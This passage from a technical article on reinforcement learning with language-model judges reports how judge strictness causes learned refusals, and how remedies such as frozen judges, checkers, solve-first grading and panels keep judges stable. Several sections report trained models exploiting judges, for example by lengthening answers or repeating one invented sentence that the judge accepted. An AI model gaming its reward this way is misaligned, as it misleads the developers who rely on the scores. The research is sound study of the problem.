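Wrong rejections can also teach the model a pattern. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this across 814 training runs in which Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept. The judges were frozen, so the experiment shows the effects of strictness, not drift.

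If a stricter judge cuts every answer's score equally, the cut no longer cancels out, because "I don't know" still earns a fixed reward of 0.5 and every answer loses value compared with it. The judge's overall scoring level matters in any loop that gives a fixed reward for an alternative, such as declining to answer.

Each judge gave a probability that an answer was correct, and Yue and Vance made the judge stricter by raising the threshold for acceptance. The table shows the results for Llama with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, on questions about well-known people, places and works. Scores are out of 100, with half a point for each "I don't know" answer. Llama scored 80.7 before training and 83.7 after training with an answer key.

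| Answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Model's score after training | Known capitals of former states refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13% | 49% | 0.38 | 81.7 | 0% |
| 64% | 26% | 18% | 0.56 | 81.0 | 42% |
| 49% | 42% | 6% | 0.52 | 74.3 | 88% |
| 37% | 56% | 2% | 0.42 | 69.0 | 98% |

The strictest judge was slightly better than the most lenient one at telling correct answers from wrong ones, yet the model it trained scored 12.7 points lower. It accepted only 37% of answers, although Llama answered 83% of the training questions correctly. At that acceptance rate, even a judge that ranked answers perfectly would reject 1 − 0.37/0.83, or 55%, of the correct ones, so most of the strictest judge's wrong rejections were unavoidable.

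Those rejections did the most damage on questions about former states, as the last column shows. Yue and Vance asked the trained models for the capitals of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia, and 65 present-day ones, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training with each of four judges at its strictest setting, it refused to name 89% to 98% of the former states' capitals it had known, but only 1% to 6% of the present-day ones. Qwen refused to name 53% to 82% of the former states' capitals it had known.

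The models could still produce the answers. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the correct capital for 95% of the questions it had refused, and Qwen did so for 90%.

To separate the effect of the judges' preferences from that of strictness, they also trained models with an answer key that rejected correct answers at random. They matched these models to the judge-trained ones by how often they said "I don't know". With random rejections, Llama lost 50% of the former capitals and Qwen lost 19%, so strictness alone caused part of the loss. Across all new questions, the judge-trained models refused 25.5 known answers per 100 and the randomly trained models 26.6, so the judges' preferences changed which answers the models gave up but hardly changed how many.

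Another control removed the judge altogether. An answer key that copied one judge's rejections on the training questions produced almost the same refusals as the judge itself. The 750 training questions included only twelve capitals of former states that the models answered correctly. Yue and Vance then set the verdicts on those twelve by hand and left the rest of the copy unchanged:

| Correct answers rejected, of twelve | Former capitals refused by Llama | Former capitals refused by Qwen |
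|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the mean of two runs, which sometimes differed widely. With none of the twelve rejected, Llama refused 9% in one run and 54% in the other. A more lenient version with three runs per setting gave a clearer result. Rejecting all twelve raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%. Its overall rate of saying "I don't know" stayed between 6% and 8%, so a developer who watched only that rate would have missed the loss.

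The models' refusal rates also differed more sharply between kinds of question than the judge's rejection rates did. One judge, OLMo-2, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. Llama learned to refuse 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The reward explains much of this, because answering gets a higher average reward than "I don't know" only when the judge accepts more than half of the answers to that kind of question.

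A developer can look for such patterns before training by counting the judge's rejections for each kind of question, using answers that the untrained model gives consistently. In the strictest setting, the kinds of question with more rejections tended to be the ones Llama later refused more often (a rank correlation of 0.65). The counts were no help in the lenient setting, and they can miss a problem inside a broad category. For example, capitals as a whole had the lowest rejection count because most of the training questions were about familiar countries.

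Even an answer key can cause this harm if it rejects too many correct answers. On one question set, the key rejected 37% to 39% of the correct answers because it recognized only a few short phrasings. Four of six Qwen runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to every question. All rewards were then 0.5, so the training signal had collapsed. The uniform-group rate would show this collapse, but the share of extreme scores would not, because no score was at the floor or ceiling.

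### False rejections and false acceptances compared

In the same experiments, the judges' false acceptances carried over to new questions much less. Each judge accepted its own model's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on the training questions but only 3 on new ones. The models had memorized individual wrong answers that they couldn't use on other questions. After training with the most lenient setting of the Qwen judge, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with an answer key.

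The effects were mild only when two conditions held. First, the wrong answers that the grader rewarded had to lack a common form. When a grader rewarded long wrong answers, answers to new questions became longer in all eight runs. Second, training had to penalize straying from the original model. In one run without that penalty, a model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

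Random false acceptances seem to do more harm than random false rejections. Gupta and Joshi cite a programming experiment that held discrimination at 0.3. The final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. Tan and colleagues also found that false acceptances did more harm in their arithmetic experiments.

GRPO's formula suggests that whether false acceptances or false rejections weaken the training signal more depends on how often the model is right. Suppose 20% of answers are correct. One judge accepts 30% of the correct answers and no wrong ones, and another accepts every correct answer and 70% of the wrong ones. Both have a discrimination of 0.3. In groups of eight, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by 0.73 with the strict judge and 0.61 with the lenient one. The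 gap is larger with the strict judge because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is smaller when the pass rate is further from 50%. If 80% of answers are correct, the two figures swap. False acceptances therefore weaken the signal more on hard tasks, and false rejections weaken it more on easy ones.

Errors that arise naturally can't be ranked simply either. In one study in the survey, repairing a mathematics checker's false rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. In another, programming tests that accepted some wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. Both errors did far less harm than the "python" flaw, which the model could trigger at will.

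The two models in Yue and Vance's experiment also responded differently to a stricter judge. Llama, which was usually right, gained nothing from any increase in strictness. Qwen answered only 65% of the training questions correctly and had more to gain from learning when to abstain. Its score rose from 65.5 with the lenient judge to 70.4 when the judge accepted about half of the answers. This comparison excludes one run of six, which ended in constant refusal. When the judge accepted only 35%, the score fell back to 66.9.

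## Ways to keep a judge stable

The simplest remedy for judge drift is to stop updating the judge. However, the judge then keeps its existing errors, which the model being trained can learn to exploit. Most other remedies try to reduce those errors, either by training the judge or by changing how it reaches a verdict.

### Freezing the judge

A frozen judge needs no training, only memory for a separate copy of its weights. It is less certain how long the judge stays useful. J-Zero tests this most directly. In J-Zero, a Challenger model writes tasks, a Solver model answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The judge is a reward model, which outputs a number directly instead of writing a verdict.

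Chu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for ten rounds, updating the judge after each one, and compared this with training under a frozen judge. Scores rose at a similar pace for three rounds, after which the frozen-judge run levelled off. They also tried a smaller judge:

| Judge | Average on tasks with checkable answers | Average on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 44.91 | 9.58 |
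| 8B, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8B, updated | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3B, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3B, updated | 52.62 | 22.33 |

Freezing the 8B judge kept 82% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the Solver's answers becoming too good for the fixed judge to tell apart. The 3B results fit this explanation less well. If the judge's ability set the limit, the Solver should have plateaued earlier with the smaller judge, but it scored 3.2 points higher on open-ended tasks with the frozen 3B judge than with the frozen 8B judge. That difference is larger than the 2.75 points gained by updating the 3B judge, so the choice of judge can matter as much as whether to freeze it.

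*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The judge reads a source document, writes a rubric for a task based on it, and grades answers against that rubric. The model in training doesn't see the document and has to search for the information. For all three models tested, the average over eight open-ended benchmarks rose in each of three rounds, for example from 37.7 to 43.1 for Qwen3-8B. Three rounds are too few to contradict the plateau in J-Zero, and OLMo-3-7B's gains were already shrinking, from 5.1 points to 2.1 and then 0.6.

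Freezing the judge did not stop the model from exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, so Kwan and colleagues multiplied the rubric score by a factor that is 1 for short answers and falls smoothly to a low minimum as answers get longer. Without this factor, Qwen3-8B scored about as well as the full system for two rounds, then dropped to 32.8, almost five points below its score before training. The model had shortened its reasoning to make room for longer answers.

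The rubric mattered more than the size of the grader. In one round of training, varying the grader from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the benchmark average by at most 0.7 points. Replacing the 8B rubric writer with a 4B one lowered the average by 2.8 points, because the smaller model often left specific facts out of the rubric, so almost any answer on the topic could pass. Replacing the 8B writer with a 32B one raised the average by only 0.5 points.

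### Training the judge against a check

Updating a judge is safer when the training signal does not come from the judge's own scores. J-Zero uses pairs of answers and treats one as better based on how the system produced them. Some pairs rank an answer assembled from solved sub-tasks above a single attempt. Others rank the Solver's answer above the Challenger's, because the Challenger is not trained to answer.

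Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic. In the first round, Claude picked the Solver's answer in 87.9% of the Solver–Challenger pairs, but it picked the assembled answer in only 21.1% of the other pairs. Training used equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, so only about 55% of the labels matched Claude's choices. The assembled answers later won 70% to 80% of their comparisons, while the Solver's win rate fell to about 66%.

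Each kind of pair raised the overall score on its own. The score was 34.54 with a frozen judge, 35.95 with Solver–Challenger pairs, 36.62 with assembled-answer pairs and 37.59 with both. The judge also improved from 92.6% to 94.0% on RM-Bench, an independent test of picking the better of two answers. The gain was largest, from 85.1% to 89.9%, where the better answer had the plainer style. This is useful because a judge that prefers polish over substance is easy to exploit.

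The level of J-Zero's scores can still drift, because the pairs train the judge only to put scores in the right order. The system converts raw scores to rewards with an S-shaped function that flattens near 0 and 1. Raw scores of 0 and 1 become rewards of 0.50 and 0.73, but if both scores drift up by 4, the rewards become 0.982 and 0.993. The order stays the same, but the gap narrows. J-Zero also selects training tasks by the spread of their rewards, so a shift could change which tasks the Solver practises.

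*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses no outside labels in the judge's reward. The judge decides whether an answer satisfies each rule in a list and explains why. A copy of the same model, the checker, grades the judge's reasoning from 0 to 4, and this grade is the judge's reward. After every update, the program copies the new weights into the checker. The experiment trains only a judge, so it does not show what would happen if an answering model adapted to the judge at the same time.

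In one version, the checker also gave a yes or no for each rule. Its reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698 between steps 10 and 100 while the judge's accuracy stayed at 0.73. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the shared format, since training the judge to write "yes" also made the checker more likely to write it. When the checker gave a single number instead, its reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and the judge's accuracy from 0.724 to 0.787.

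They then compared different checkers for a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B. In the table, each cell with an arrow gives the peak result and the result at the end of training. The last column is a correlation with human ratings, and the others are percentages.

| Checker | Hard rules, labelled by people | RubricBench | HealthBench | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained judge) | 60.8 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 0.422 |
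| Copy updated at every step | 73.7 → 75.9 | 79.1 → 77.8 | 85.9 → 82.9 | 0.441 → 0.345 |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 62.7 → 61.3 | 76.5 → 77.8 | 85.0 → 76.0 | 0.442 → 0.454 |
| Separate 27B model, never updated | 73.1 → 72.4 | 79.9 → 79.4 | 79.8 → 79.7 | 0.471 → 0.459 |

Liu and colleagues' results support the claim that an updated copy works better than a frozen copy of a weak model, but not their broader conclusion that the judge and checker need to change together. The 27B checker was also frozen, yet it nearly matched the updated copy on hard rules and beat it on RubricBench and summaries. It did worse on HealthBench, where the judge ended up below its starting level. Its results were the most stable, changing by at most 0.7 percentage points after their peak.

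With the updated copy, accuracy on hard rules kept rising while results on the other three tests fell. The late checker had become lenient and gave grades of 3 or 4 to mediocre reasoning. To decide when to stop, Liu and colleagues combined two measurements on 100 labelled prompts:

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1 - e)}{3}$$

A is the judge's accuracy and e is the checker's average error as a fraction of the four-point scale. The checker's error counts double because comparing two outputs involves two grades. V peaked at 0.742 at step 130. By step 200, accuracy had risen to 0.759, but the checker's error had grown to 0.33, so V fell to about 0.70.

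Those 100 prompts are the only outside reference in the system, and they are used to decide when training stops, so they don't determine which reasoning is rewarded. If the judge and its copy share a misconception, the copy will reward it. The checker needs no training of its own, but it writes one output for each of the judge's, which roughly doubles the number of outputs to generate.

DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a system for mathematical proofs, uses a second verifier to check whether the faults reported by the first are real. This kind of check targets the failure in the CoMAS chemistry example, where the judge supported the lowest score with invented objections. It protects against undeserved strictness more than against leniency, because a second verifier that examines only the reported faults will miss any that the first overlooked. It also needs an outside reference, such as proofs graded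 by people, or both verifiers may come to accept the same invented fault.

### Setting roles against each other

Because the solution and critique rewards in CoMAS always add up to 1, their expected total cannot change with the weights θ of any agent:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[r_{\text{solution}} + r_{\text{critique}}\right] = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

Solvers and critics therefore have no common incentive to make the judge lenient, unlike in the version without a scoring step.

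A balanced reward does not show that the scores are accurate. Suppose half of the solutions are correct. A perfect judge gives 1 to the correct solutions and 0 to the rest, a judge that is always wrong does the reverse, and a third judge gives 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. The mean reward is 0.5 for solutions and 0.5 for critiques in all three cases, although discrimination is 1, −1 and 0 respectively. Plotting the mean reward for each role separately would not reveal the difference.

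SCOPE keeps scores balanced by rewarding its Challenger most when the Solver's mean rubric score is 0.5. The mean stayed between 0.48 and 0.53 over three rounds. If the judge in such a system became harsher, the Challenger could restore the mean by writing easier tasks, which would hide the drift.

Opposing roles help keep tasks at a useful difficulty. When Kwan and colleagues stopped updating the Challenger after the first round, the mean score rose to 0.71 because the tasks had become too easy for the Solver. The Solver's benchmark average improved by only 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 points in the full system.

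### Making the judge commit to its own answer

A judge that reads a finished solution can be misled by how plausible it looks. Zhou tested two prompts meant to make Qwen3-4B work independently when it judged the trained model's answers to 128 mathematics questions. The first told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. The second required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept only a match. With this prompt, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers.

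The sample contained only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% means the judge accepted just one of them. Results were similar in a larger test of 1,319 questions, where the judge solved each question without seeing the model's answer at all. It accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

The low rate follows from the matching rule. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If s is the share of these questions that the judge solves correctly, then

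$$\text{false-positive rate} \le 1 - s$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93%, so the limit was 7%. The 71.9% rate is far above that, which shows that the judge told to solve the problem was not solving it independently.

The same rule makes a weak judge too strict, because the judge can accept a correct answer only if it finds that answer itself. If it solves 30% of the questions, and is no more likely to solve the ones the model answered correctly, it will reject about 70% of correct answers.

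Programs are harder to compare because two correct ones can look different. Zhou used the judge's verdict to select the best of 16 programs. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the judge–truth gap from 0.378 to 0.227 with an 8B judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 with a 1.7B judge, which solved few of the problems.

Zhou also trained a model with the judge's independent answers as the reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the false-positive rate of an ordinary judge rose from 65% to 89%. This reward prevented score inflation but left the model's accuracy about the same.

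These experiments favoured the method because the judge could reason, while the model in training had to answer without reasoning. In an ordinary loop, a model judging itself would reason in both roles, so it could repeat its own mistakes as judge and accept them. A higher token limit may also explain part of the method's advantage over an ordinary judge. When Gemma was the model in training, the independent solver could write 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256.

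A judge that solves the question itself needs less computation if it doesn't see the model's answer. One solution can then serve a whole group, so grading eight answers takes one solution and eight comparisons. But a mistake in that solution affects all eight rewards. Solving each question several times and using the most common answer reduces that risk. If the judge does see the model's answer, it has to write a new solution for each answer it grades.

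For tasks without a single right answer, Zhou suggests committing to rubrics or executable tests instead. SCOPE's judge wrote its rubric before the answers existed but still favoured long answers. A rubric fixed in advance keeps the criteria from adapting to an answer, but the judge must still decide whether the answer meets them.

### Rewarding the judge for accuracy

To make a self-judge more accurate, Soft-SVeRL adds labelled examples to its training, along with a penalty against always-yes collapse. The penalty, which uses checklist items that answers fail, discourages a general increase in yes verdicts. With these safeguards, Command R7B gained 3.1 points on IFEval instead of getting worse. Dash and colleagues also report gains of up to 11.1 points when a separate model acts as the judge, so sharing weights may save memory but reduce performance.

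Splitting a verdict into checklist items also makes the reward less noisy. The variance of a single yes/no verdict can be as high as 0.25. Dash and colleagues show that if the errors on K items are independent, the variance of their average is at most 1/(4K), or 0.05 for five items. The drawback is that an answer that fails one of five essential requirements still gets 0.8, even from a perfect judge.

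Rewarding a judge for matching labels can encourage it to reject everything. Suppose 40 of 100 labelled answers are correct, and a weak judge accepts 30% of the correct ones and 25% of the wrong ones. It matches 57 labels, 12 by accepting and 45 by rejecting, but it would match 60 if it rejected every answer.

A penalty for false rejections can remove this incentive. Let the judge earn 1 for rejecting a wrong answer, lose λ for rejecting a correct one, and get 0 for accepting. If a is the share of correct answers, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, its average reward is

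$$(1-a)(1-\text{FPR}) - \lambda a(1-\text{TPR})$$

Setting λ to (1 − a)/a turns this into

$$(1-a)(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

The reward is now proportional to discrimination. Accepting everything, rejecting everything and guessing at random all give an average reward of 0. In the example, λ is 1.5 and the weak judge receives an average of 0.03 per answer, so rejecting everything no longer increases its reward.

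The right penalty, λ, depends on the share of labelled answers that are correct. If that share fell from 40% to 10%, λ would have to rise from 1.5 to 9. A developer can avoid this adjustment by training the judge on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, which keeps λ at 1. The training data has to include both kinds. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed correct functions from training, their bug-finding model ended up labelling every correct function as buggy.

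### Using several judges

A panel can reduce errors that its members make separately. It is less useful when the same features of an answer mislead all of them. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. If their errors were independent, a panel that requires all three to agree would accept 12.5%. The actual figure is

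$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^3 + 0.1^3) = 0.365$$

If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the panel accepts 0.9³, or 73%.

Zhou's strict panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma still accepted 55% of wrong answers after the mildest training run. If the members' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 47%, the product of their individual acceptance rates (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Shared errors therefore account for about eight points of the 55%, and most of the failure came from having two very lenient members.

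But training on one judge's verdicts also made the answers more convincing to the other judges. Of 255 wrong answers that all three judges newly accepted, 117 had previously convinced none of them.

Making the panel the reward gave the model a direct incentive to satisfy all three members. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and discrimination fell from 0.36 to 0.06. A separate 14B judge that had no part in the reward also accepted more wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%.

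A panel can still help before the model has adapted to it. On programs from an untrained model, a strict panel accepted 16% of wrong answers, while its best member accepted 26%. However, each extra judge takes more compute, and a panel that requires agreement rejects every correct answer that any member rejects.

A strict panel can't accept more wrong answers than its strictest member. Adding a judge that solves the problem independently and accepts 1% of wrong answers would therefore limit the panel's rate to 1%. The other members could then add little except false rejections, so using the independent judge alone would usually work better and take less compute.

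### Choosing a design for two loops

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 2,000 mathematics questions and has a key with a numerical answer to each. A program should set the reward, ordinarily without a language-model judge. Before training, the developer should read about 200 rejected answers to see whether the program rejects correct answers because of their format. If it does, a frozen judge can compare each rejected answer with the key and decide only whether the two are equivalent.

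If only 400 questions have answer keys, the developer can use them to test an independent solver before using it to grade the rest. A solver that gets 90% of the questions on one topic right will accept at most about 10% of wrong answers on that topic, provided the questions without keys are similar. If it gets only 40% right on another topic, it could accept up to about 60% of wrong answers and will probably reject more than half of the correct ones. The developer should leave out questions on that topic or pay for keys.

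Now suppose the task is to write advice for tenants, using official housing guidance as the source. There is no single correct letter, so matching answers won't work. A reasonable design has five parts:

1. **Judge.** Use a frozen model from outside the loop, preferably one that is stronger than the model in training. Run it locally so that a vendor cannot change it.
2. **Rubric.** Have a capable model write criteria for each question from the guidance before training starts. Include criteria that penalize false statements, and have a housing adviser correct a sample.
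3. **Length.** Reduce the reward smoothly once a letter exceeds a reasonable length, as SCOPE does.
4. **Human labels.** Ask advisers to label 200 acceptable and 200 unacceptable letters, and keep these out of training.
5. **Stages.** Pause after about 40 training steps and have advisers label a batch of new letters.

The first pause comes at step 40 because two earlier runs ran into trouble soon after that point. SCOPE without its length factor broke down between steps 40 and 60 of the Solver's training, and J-Zero's frozen-judge run levelled off after about step 45. The right interval also depends on the batch size and learning rate, so the developer should adjust it after the first stage.

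If the new letters contain errors that the judge accepts, the developer should correct the rubric or replace the judge before continuing. If the letters are sound but the judge can no longer rank them, the developer can train it on a separate set of recent letters that advisers have labelled, half of them acceptable and half unacceptable. The developer should use the updated judge in the loop only if it distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable letters better than before on new letters, and no worse on the original 400. The developer then keeps it frozen throughout the next stage.
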